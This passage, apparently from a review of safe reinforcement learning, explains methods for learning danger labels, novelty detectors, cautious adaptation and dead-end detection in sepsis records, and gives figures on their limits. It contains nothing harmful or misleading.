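A person can label dangers without the agent having to approach them, because a program can generate examples to label. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method of this kind. It constructs imagined behaviour using a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A user labels each step of this behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe. A set of neural networks then learns to predict the labels and turns them into rewards, with a low reward for unsafe steps.

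ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour to ask about. It looks for cases where the networks disagree, and for cases unlike any the user has labelled. It also looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which reveals bad actions that the networks wrongly rate as good, and for behaviour with the lowest, which supplies examples of danger. In each search, it maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

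where τ is the imagined behaviour, J measures how well it fits the kind sought, p is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how realistic it must be. In terms of the labour formula, the search for low rewards reduces ρ, because the program no longer has to wait for danger to turn up. In a car-racing game, leaving out this search hurt performance more than leaving out any of the others.

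Reddy and colleagues tested the safety of ReQueST in a square area with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to classify all unsafe states correctly without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that had people label only real behaviour in the training setting identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs.

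This test made the task easy in several ways. A program with access to the true rewards played the user, and the researchers wrote the world model by hand. They also set λ to zero, so the questions did not have to be realistic. The agent can move only a hundredth of the square's width per step, but each question showed a single jump from the start to any point in the square, so the simulated user was in effect labelling points on a map.

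Car racing was closer to a practical case because the program had to learn its world model from images. Realistic questions worked best in this game. The world model was trained on data from random driving, which can itself be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe human demonstrations instead, and note that one world model can be used for many tasks. ReQueST did better in car racing than methods that asked only about real behaviour, mainly because those methods rarely produced examples of unsafe driving. In the square area, ReQueST's advantage disappeared when the test started from the same corner as the training.

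*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with real people. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying to stay safe, and the world model learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours drawing curves over short videos generated by the world model, with high values when the agent was near an apple and negative values when it was near the edge. To act, the agent used the world model to simulate 128 sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first half of the best one, and planned again.

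This agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Depending on the size of the platform, ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while recording their exploration. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before. The contractors therefore did not need to demonstrate falls, as long as they could recognise when the agent was getting close to one.

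The total of 170 hours is nearly 40 times the labour for Pong, but only 10 of those hours went into judging behaviour. Performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 curves that the contractors drew. Safe exploration took more time, but many people could share the work because the task was easy. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this would not work for flying a helicopter, because few people have the skill to explore safely.

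The method also needs states that are visibly close to danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there is no state in between for a person to mark as risky. The world model can also be wrong. In a variant with dangerous blocks, it generated blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible at the start. The models did not stay coherent for a whole episode, so the researchers could not use them to check the finished agent before running it in the real environment. World models are still used in safety research, and *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on collision risks that a learned video model predicts.

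### Emergency stops learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations can replace danger labels if the program treats every state an expert avoids as off limits. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used this to learn an emergency stop. The program estimates how likely the expert is to visit each state during an episode. It keeps the states the expert visits often, and when the agent leaves this set, the episode ends without further reward. The program needs only the expert's states, not the actions, so videos can be enough.

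A smaller set of states leaves the agent less to explore but may cut off good routes. Suppose the expert's probabilities of visiting each removed state add up to at most ξ, an episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The best policy within the set then earns at most ξH less than the expert on average, because the expert leaves the set in at most a share ξ of episodes, and the difference in reward in each of those is at most H. With ξ = 0.02 and H = 50, the average loss is at most 1.

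The visiting probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of demonstrations, and the guarantee for this case is very loose. With 100 states, guaranteeing a loss of at most (ξ + 0.1)H with 95% confidence would take about 3.8 million demonstrations. In practice, about ten were enough on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent slips on ice between holes. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced half of its states with stops, and the agents learned much faster with little loss in final reward. The method also helped a simulated running robot, which often learned to flip onto its back and scoot along when there were no stops.

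Ainsworth and colleagues designed their stop to speed up learning, not to prevent harm. It detects novelty, so it also ends harmless detours that the expert never took. It takes effect only once the agent has left the set of states the expert visited. If a hole lies right beside the expert's path, the agent is already in the hole when the stop takes effect.

### Coarser labels and fewer interventions

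Researchers have recently tried to learn more from each human judgement. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator judges stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. The program applies each judgement to all the states in that stretch and treats the results as noisy labels. To reduce the number of judgements needed, it requests them only for behaviour it hasn't encountered before. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses even less information: it estimates how much each step contributed to a safety monitor stopping the episode, given only a record of whether the monitor did so.

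*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses one label per run, which records whether the run exceeded its safety budget. Every state in the run inherits that label, so 200 labelled runs of 1,000 steps yield about 200,000 labelled states. Many of these labels are wrong, because unsafe runs also contain harmless states. But harmless states also occur in safe runs, so a classifier can still learn which states are typical of unsafe runs. More detailed labels did not help. On one simulated running task, 19.0% of the runs kept by a filter trained on yes-or-no labels were unsafe, compared with 23.8% for a filter trained on the exact costs of the same 200 runs.

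The paper attributes this success to its environments, where a few easily separated features of the state determine whether a run is safe. The approach may work less well where danger depends on a rare combination of features. Labels for whole runs also come too late to prevent harm during data collection. In HIRL, a person had to judge each of about 20,000 Pong observations, but prevented the catastrophes while doing so.

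Other methods reduce how often a person has to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a method that learns to predict when a person would intervene, and asks for help less often as the agent's actions become more like the person's. Its signal is based on disagreement between the agent and the person, which can occur even when there is no danger.

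*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a learned model to take over most interventions from people on a real robot arm. The model adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. If the shortfall is large, it steers the arm towards a more promising state from an earlier run. Across five tasks, such as inserting a tube and folding a towel, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but there were only 20 test runs per task.

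These savings do not apply directly to catastrophes. Deng and colleagues designed the model for runs that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress", so it should not be expected to react to an arm that is progressing quickly towards a collision. The percentages also count the steps on which a person steers, whereas the labour in the formula comes from watching. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a successor whose intervention model keeps learning along with the robot, a person still stands by as a safety backstop.

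### Danger labels produced by models

The labels that require the least human work come from a model that already links images to language, because no person has to label anything. One such model, CLIP, scores how well an image matches a caption, so a program can compare each frame with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated drivers with these scores. A driver earned a small bonus when the frame matched descriptions of good driving, and the average match with descriptions of danger could increase the penalty for collisions. They counted an episode as catastrophic if its collision cost exceeded four times the allowed budget. With the scores, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, hardly changed in the medium setting (26.0%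 to 28.0%), and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easy setting.

Even the improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain. Repeating the training with the same settings shifted the result by about 8 percentage points. Some of the agents may also have avoided collisions by hardly driving. In 28.6% of their episodes, they had no collision cost but earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for agents without the scores. On a separate racing track, no score rose in the 40 steps before a collision, so the researchers found no evidence that CLIP had predicted any collisions.

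In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined what the scores respond to. They recorded drivers that never received the scores, so the scores could not influence the driving. They subtracted each frame's match with four danger captions from its match with four safe ones. In frames from the driver's viewpoint, a confidence score based on this difference began to fall about 20 steps before contact, as an early warning would. The match with the danger captions also fell, but by less than the match with the safe ones.

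The drop in CLIP's score before a collision was 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away but only 0.34 when they were near, too little to distinguish from zero. If CLIP had recognised an approaching obstacle, the drop should have been largest when obstacles were near. Negating the safe captions hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. All eight captions described a car on a racetrack, and the score apparently fell because a car about to crash has often turned away from the usual view of the track. The researchers found no clear drop before the same collisions from the other three camera positions.

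In the hardest driving setting, they also replaced the confidence score with a constant during training. The rate of catastrophic episodes was still lower than without CLIP, and they could not distinguish it from the rate with the real score. A drop in collisions alone therefore does not show that the score itself helped.

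## Tests on environments the detector has not seen

The detectors described so far were mostly used in the environment they were trained in. Kenton and colleagues tested agents and a blocker on maps that neither had seen. The new maps had different layouts but the same rules, rewards and dangers. The agent had one attempt at each map and could no longer learn.

### New maps in a gridworld

The agents trained on up to 1,000 maps of the five-by-five grid with one lava cell. In one version, they saw the whole map. In the other, called Reveal, they saw only the three-by-three area around them and uncovered the rest by moving. They trained until their performance on the training maps stopped improving.

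Kenton and colleagues compared a plain DQN with several modified agents. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained DQNs that took the action with the highest average value estimate. Another was a single DQN with a blocker. The blocker needed no human overseer because it learned from every state and action in the agent's own training, labeled by whether the agent had stepped on the lava. The researchers also combined the ensemble with the blocker.

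The plain DQN still walked into the lava on new maps after training on 1,000 others. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of running out of time. Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes, even with very few training maps, but none of them solved every new map. Agents that saw the whole map solved more new maps than those in Reveal, but the two groups had similar catastrophe rates. In earlier work that Kenton and colleagues cite, agents in similar gridworlds generalised perfectly, but only with 10,000 training maps.

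On one new map, the lava lay to the agent's left, and one of the nine networks rated "left" as the best action, but the average of the nine did not. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If each of nine networks independently chose the lava 10% of the time, a majority would choose it about 0.09% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because networks that train on the same maps share some of their mistakes.

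The blocker reduced catastrophes compared with the plain DQN, but with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker also solved fewer of the new maps. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker raised too many false alarms. A single false alarm can keep the agent from the goal, because neither the agent nor the blocker learns during the test. If the blocker wrongly rejects the only way to the goal from a certain cell, it will do so every time the agent returns there.

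### CoinRun and the jump before the lava

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. They trained five agents with PPO on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then combined them by majority vote or by averaging their policies. On new levels, the combined agents fell into the lava about as often as single agents did, except that those trained on 10 levels did slightly better.

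The suggested reason is the delay between the mistake and the catastrophe. In the gridworld, the agent reaches the lava one step after the wrong action. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later. It cannot change course in mid-air, so every state after that jump is a dead end.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. CoinRun also had larger images, a different learning algorithm and a smaller ensemble, and the study reports no blocker for CoinRun. In CoinRun, unlike in the gridworld, running out of time gave the same reward as falling into the lava, so the agents had little reason to prefer running out of time, which was harmless.

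Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the five agents' value estimates could at least be used to decide when to call a person. They used the score U = αμ + βσ, which combines the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates. Suppose α = −1 and β = 1, so that a low average and a wide spread both raise the score. In one state, all five agents estimate a value of 1. In another, the estimates are 4, 4, 4, −4 and −3, which also average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 3.7. The scores are −1 and about 2.7, whereas a score based on the average alone would be the same for both states.

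They ran the agents once on each of 1,000 new levels and drew ROC curves for predicting catastrophes within one step and within ten. For agents trained on 10 levels, including σ clearly improved the prediction one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps, where prediction was harder anyway, and less for agents trained on 25 levels.

This limits what the warning can achieve in CoinRun. One step before the lava, the agent is already in the air, so even a person who takes over the controls cannot save it. To be useful, the warning would have to come before the jump, where the score is weaker.

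### How novelty detectors work

The σ in this score measures disagreement about value. Novelty detectors for agents often measure disagreement about the next state instead. In **ensemble disagreement**, several networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, each using a slightly different sample of the training data. Their predictions tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions is the novelty score.

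Such a detector never checks the predictions against what happens. If a robot's motor weakens while the robot is in a familiar position, the networks still agree with each other, although all of them are now wrong. A detector based on **prediction error** compares the prediction with the real next state. The best-known example is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. Each of its networks draws several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest of these:

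score = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²,

where s′ is the real next state and the minimum runs over all the predicted states ŝ′. Using the nearest prediction keeps the score low when the environment is random but behaves as usual.

A third family of detectors looks at **density or distance** and needs no prediction. A density detector estimates how common states like the current one were in training. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state x lies from the training average m, taking into account which features normally vary together:

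score = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training states. Suppose two sensor readings each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2, the score is about 4. If one reads 2 and the other −2, it is 80, because the readings normally rise and fall together.

### Which changes they catch and miss

Researchers test these detectors by changing something in a simulator and measuring how well the detector's score separates the changed steps from normal ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered physical parameters or corrupted the images, and found that ensembles worked best of the three uncertainty methods they compared. Danesh and Fern added sensor failures, wind and changes to the agent's body, according to the overview in *DEEDEE*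 (2025).

Most early tests used noise that was independent from one step to the next. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out that many real faults persist, such as dust on a camera lens, which causes the same error in every image. They generated noise in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a small random amount. Its step-to-step changes are about 4.5 times smaller than those of independent noise of the same overall size, so it has little effect on one-step predictions. The leading detectors, including PEDM, failed to identify it.

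Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over a window of recent observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It scores how unusual these statistics are. DEXTER detected the persistent noise reliably, but this was the type of fault they had in mind when they criticised the earlier methods.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs. Each change began a third of the way through a run of up to 500 steps. The table lists the detector with the highest AUC for each change. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the changed steps. The delay is measured at each detector's own alarm threshold, and a run without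 an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Change | Best detector | AUC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
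| Engine control sticks | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Large sensor faults are easy to detect. Late readings are hard to detect because each one shows a state the lander was in a few steps earlier, so it looks normal on its own. Larger changes to the lander's motion are also easier to detect. PEDM's AUC was 0.927 when each step changed the lander's state by 2.2 times the normal amount, and 0.608 when the change was only 15% larger than normal.

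PEDM's long delays come largely from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score on normal validation data. This makes false alarms rare, but in most runs the alarm came very late or not at all. The time-series detector detected the larger movements almost as well (AUC 0.899) and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average.

The scores of many detectors drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing steps before and after a change counts this drift as successful detection. To avoid this, Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the score from an undisturbed run at the same step. For one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, this correction lowered the average AUC from 0.901 to 0.539. That detector had also separated late steps from early ones in runs without any change, with an AUC of 0.812.

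*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. A new detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUC, at 0.958. PEDM averaged 0.917, DEXTER 0.905, ensemble disagreement 0.864, Mahalanobis distance 0.827 and density 0.715.

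ACTI uses one network to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one. It measures how much the difference in fit between the two deviates from normal for that point in the episode, and averages this deviation over 20 steps. A version with only the network that predicts the next state had about the same AUC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Much of the benefit came from the averaging, which raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium-sized changes but delayed the alarm by four steps.

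These averages make novelty detection look easier than it is, because they cover only the four changes that the researchers could set up reliably in all six environments: random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift and a stuck control. In the first comparison, the best detector scored at least 0.919 on each of these. The researchers could test late readings in only two environments, where ACTI's AUC was about 0.68.

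In the larger comparison, PEDM took an average of 12.5 steps to raise an alarm and ACTI took 11.1, at thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would take about 20 steps on average. A 5% rate would also produce about 50 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps, too many for a person to check.

### New situations and dangerous ones

The benchmarks label every step after the change as positive, whether or not the agent is in trouble. *OOD-RL-Bench* edited five of its nine changes into recordings of finished runs. The agent never acted on the false readings, so they could not have caused a crash. A high AUC therefore shows that a detector recognises change, but does not show whether it recognises danger.

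The novelty of a state doesn't show whether the agent can handle it. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes. The robot may well manage a larger cube, but it has never learned to handle a ball. A detector that works only from the image flags both objects as new.

Novelty detection would not have helped much on the new gridworld maps either, because Kenton and colleagues drew them from the same distribution as the training maps. A detector based on a map's general appearance would flag nothing, and one that flags every unfamiliar layout would flag all the test maps, including those the agent can solve.

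### Cautious adaptation

A detector can learn about danger and uncertainty together if its training environments differ in ways the agent is not told about. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in a method called CARL. The agent first trains in many simulated environments where failures do no harm. It learns one ensemble of models that predicts the next state and another that predicts whether a state is catastrophic.

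In one task, a car has to turn right without touching the edge of the road. The car's width varies between 0.05 and 0.1 during training, and the models do not receive the width. Suppose the centre of the car is 0.04 from the edge. The 40% of training cars that are wider than 0.08 would touch it. A well-trained predictor therefore estimates a 40% risk at that distance, which gives an agent that does not know its width a reason to stay further away.

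In the new environment, the agent simulates many sequences of actions and gives each sequence A the score

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λg(A),

where R is the expected reward, g the probability of catastrophe added up over the predicted states, and λ the weight of the penalty. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Because it evaluates whole sequences, it can reject an action that leads to harm several steps later, which the gridworld blocker could not do. It also keeps updating its model of the dynamics with what it experiences.

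A second version needs no labels for catastrophic states. It scores a sequence by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. Suppose a fast turn has ten predicted outcomes, eight with a reward of 100 and two with −100, while a slow turn always earns 50. The fast turn has the higher average, 60, but its worst five outcomes average only 20, so the agent takes the slow turn.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the car, a pole-balancing cart, a running robot with a disabled joint, and a robot hand that rotates two balls. They compared these versions with agents that had similar models but did not plan cautiously, and with other methods for adapting to new conditions. Caution slightly reduced the reward in conditions similar to training but helped in conditions that differed more. With a car width of 0.2, twice the training maximum, only the agent with the catastrophe predictor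 managed the turn. It drove more slowly and took a wider line, while the others hit the edge in nearly every episode.

The version without danger labels was less reliable. It dropped the balls more often than the agent without caution, and in the running task it earned about 750 points, compared with about 1,400 for the version with the catastrophe predictor. Low reward was evidently a poor substitute for danger labels.

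CARL reduces failures in the new environment but does not prevent them. Training covered pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL's only advantage was keeping the pole up for longer. The car example shows one reason. A car of width 0.2 touches the edge when its centre is 0.1 away, but every training car was safe at that distance. The predictor therefore has no examples of danger there, so any safety margin must come from uncertainty about how the car will move or from extrapolation.

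### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that more varied training may not be enough to close such gaps, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does. The experiments change the goal but keep the environment the same.

They prove a version of this claim for linear systems, where the next state is Ax + Bu + Dw. The current state is x, the action is u, the disturbance is w, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each deviation from the zero state. A second matrix, R, sets the penalty for actions and is the same for all tasks. For each task, K_unsafe(Q) is the best controller when worst-case disturbances are ignored, and K_safe(Q) is the best controller under the worst disturbances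 of limited total size.

The proof compares the Lipschitz constants of these two functions. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If it is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, which makes it harder to infer the controller for a new task from examples. The theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe),

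where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of A, B and R line up.

The safe controller is provably harder to generalise, in this sense, only if the factor in square brackets exceeds 1. With α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal to 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), so ‖A‖ must be below 0.167. The theorem's conditions allow ‖A‖ up to 0.261 in this case, so between 0.167 and 0.261 the theorem applies but does not show which controller is harder to generalise. The factor never exceeds 1/(2‖A‖), so it is very large only when ‖A‖ is close to zero, in systems that return to rest almost at once without control. The theorem also requires A, B and D to be symmetric and to commute with each other and with R. In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues found a higher constant for the safe controller even when these conditions did not hold.

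They then trained agents in three settings to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents controlled a linear system in the first setting, flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position in the second, and carried out customer-management tasks in a simulated browser in the third. The browser agent was a small language model, and its teacher was a larger model. The table gives the average difference between the agent's outputs and the teacher's. The units differ between settings, so only figures within a setting are comparable.

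| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

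In every setting, the safe teacher was much harder to imitate on new tasks, although the gap on training tasks was small. The errors measure distance from the teacher, not crashes or rule violations, so they don't show how much more dangerous the agents became. The study also covers only imitation learning, not learning by trial and error.

These experiments test policies, not detectors. Some detectors may not have this problem. The quadcopter's forbidden regions are fixed cubes and only the target changes between tasks, so a blocker that recognises the cubes does not need to know the target. A safety critic is more likely to have the problem, because its estimate depends on what the policy does next, which changes with the task. In the customer-management setting, the danger of an action can depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has told the user it is about to save personal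 data.

Even if a blocker rejected every move into a cube, the quadcopter's policy would still have to find a route around the cubes, and that route is different for each target.

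## Hospital records as evidence of dead ends

In a simulator, researchers can check a warning by letting the agent continue to see what happens. Doctors cannot try treatments on patients to see which ones kill, so a medical detector has to learn from the treatments doctors chose. FOCAL also learned from recorded runs, but its developers could then test it in the simulator. Hospitals do have detailed records, because intensive-care units regularly record vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses, and note whether the patient survived.

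Fatemi and colleagues used hospital records to learn which treatments to avoid rather than which one is best. To find the best treatment, a program needs to know how every alternative would have turned out, and doctors may never have tried some of them on similar patients. A program can identify a treatment that often leads to death without knowing which treatment is best. Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, told MIT News that learning what to avoid therefore takes less data.

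### Two value functions and a limit on each treatment

The method, dead-end discovery, first turns each patient's history into a state. A neural network trained to predict the next measurements compresses the measurements and treatments so far into this state of 64 numbers.

Two more networks then learn values from the same records. The D-network receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The R-network receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards, so a death two days away counts as much as one four hours away. This avoids the problem of the discounted safety critic, which could overlook a long dead end.

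If the D-network's estimate Q_D(s, a) were exact, −Q_D(s, a) would be the lowest probability of death that doctors could still achieve after giving treatment a in state s. It is the sum of three probabilities, each of which depends on s and a:

−Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies before the next step. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both outcomes but dies later despite the best possible care. In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

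The **security condition** limits how often a policy π may choose a risky treatment. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then π(s, a) must be at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end may therefore have a probability of at most 20%. The records do not mark dead ends, so nobody can calculate P_D directly. But M_D is never negative, so a policy meets the condition whenever

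π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

Every stay in the records ends in either recovery or death, so with exact estimates Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and the R-network would be redundant. But both networks make errors, so the program raises a flag only if both estimates cross their thresholds. A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. The program flags a state by comparing the median estimate over all treatments with the same thresholds.

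### An invented patient

Suppose doctors can choose among five treatments, with the values in the table. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Treatment | Q_D | Q_R | Highest allowed probability | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Red |
| B | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Red |
| C | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Red |
| D | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Yellow |
| E | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | None |

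After treatment A, 10% of patients die before the next step and 30% enter a dead end. The other 60% reach a state where one in six dies even with the best care. The lowest possible risk of death is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. The security condition would allow A to be chosen with a probability of up to 0.6, so the limit based on Q_D is slightly stricter.

These limits still allow many bad choices. A policy that picks A and B half the time each stays within them, although at least 42.5% of its patients would die, compared with 10% for treatment E. The condition completely rules out only treatments that are certain to end in death.

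The median values are those of treatment C, so the state gets a red flag. Yet the patient has a 90% chance of recovery with treatment E, so the state is far from a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues use the median because the highest estimate might be an error about a treatment with few records. A red flag therefore marks a state in which at least half of the treatments look risky, and Fatemi and colleagues warn readers not to interpret red flags as mathematical dead ends.

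### Flags in patients with sepsis

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database from a hospital in Boston, and contained 44 measurements averaged over four-hour steps. Each of the 25 treatments combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

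The researchers held back a fifth of the patients for testing, and 282 of those patients died. The table shows the share of test patients whose state had a flag at a given time before the end of their record. Each row covers only patients with records that long, and the yellow columns exclude red flags.

| Hours before the end | Died, red | Died, yellow | Survived, red | Survived, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
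| 72 | 0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and usually brief. Only 0.5% of survivors kept one for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of the patients who died. But four hours before the end, the detector showed no flag of either colour for about 60% of the patients who died.

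The false-alarm rates in the table are per check, not per stay, so the share of survivors who are flagged at some point is higher. Fatemi and colleagues also appear to have chosen the thresholds after looking at the test patients' scores, which would make the results look better than they would be for new patients.

They then compared the treatments doctors gave with the alternatives, using 74 patients who died and 77 who survived. All had at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The two groups' estimates were similar before the flag and diverged afterwards. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Even among survivors, the treatments given had clearly worse estimates than the five best of the 25 options.

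Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends. They also report that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. This figure is the share of treatments with a red flag 24 hours before death, so it depends on the networks' estimates rather than the treatments' observed effects. Doctors raise doses because a patient is getting worse, which would produce the same pattern even if the treatments helped.

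### Using the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) estimates a distribution of outcomes for each treatment instead of one average. To score a treatment, the program draws 1,000 outcomes from this distribution and averages the worst fraction α of them, which is the worst 100 when α = 0.1. This average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is never higher than the ordinary average, so replacing Q_D with it makes the limit on each treatment stricter, and the security condition still holds. The method also lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the records, much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues made untried actions look dangerous.

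Killian and colleagues tested the method on 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. It raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. The AUC for distinguishing survivors from patients who died rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

Both the penalty on rare treatments and the estimation of a distribution contributed to the improvement. Adding either one alone to the original method raised the AUC to 0.77. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the new method's AUC stayed close to 0.70 when the researchers trained it on 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data, then jumped to 0.79 with all of it.

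The earlier warnings came with many more false alarms. The following table shows how many test patients got a flag at any time during their stay. Killian and colleagues used the yellow thresholds for the original method, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the new one. The last column is calculated from their figures for 167 patients who died and about 1,070 who survived.

| Method | Flagged among patients who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
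|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| Distributional, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| Distributional, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

At α = 0.1, the detector misses few deaths, but a flag is only weak evidence that a patient will die. About 17% of flagged patients died, compared with 13.5% of all patients.

The definition of the score partly explains this. The only real outcomes are −1 for death and 0 for survival. If the risk of death is p, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −p/α, or −1 if p is greater than α. With α = 0.1 and a threshold of −0.5, an exact estimate would raise a flag at a risk of only 5%. The learned distributions are smoother, but a small α still makes the risk needed to raise a flag much lower.

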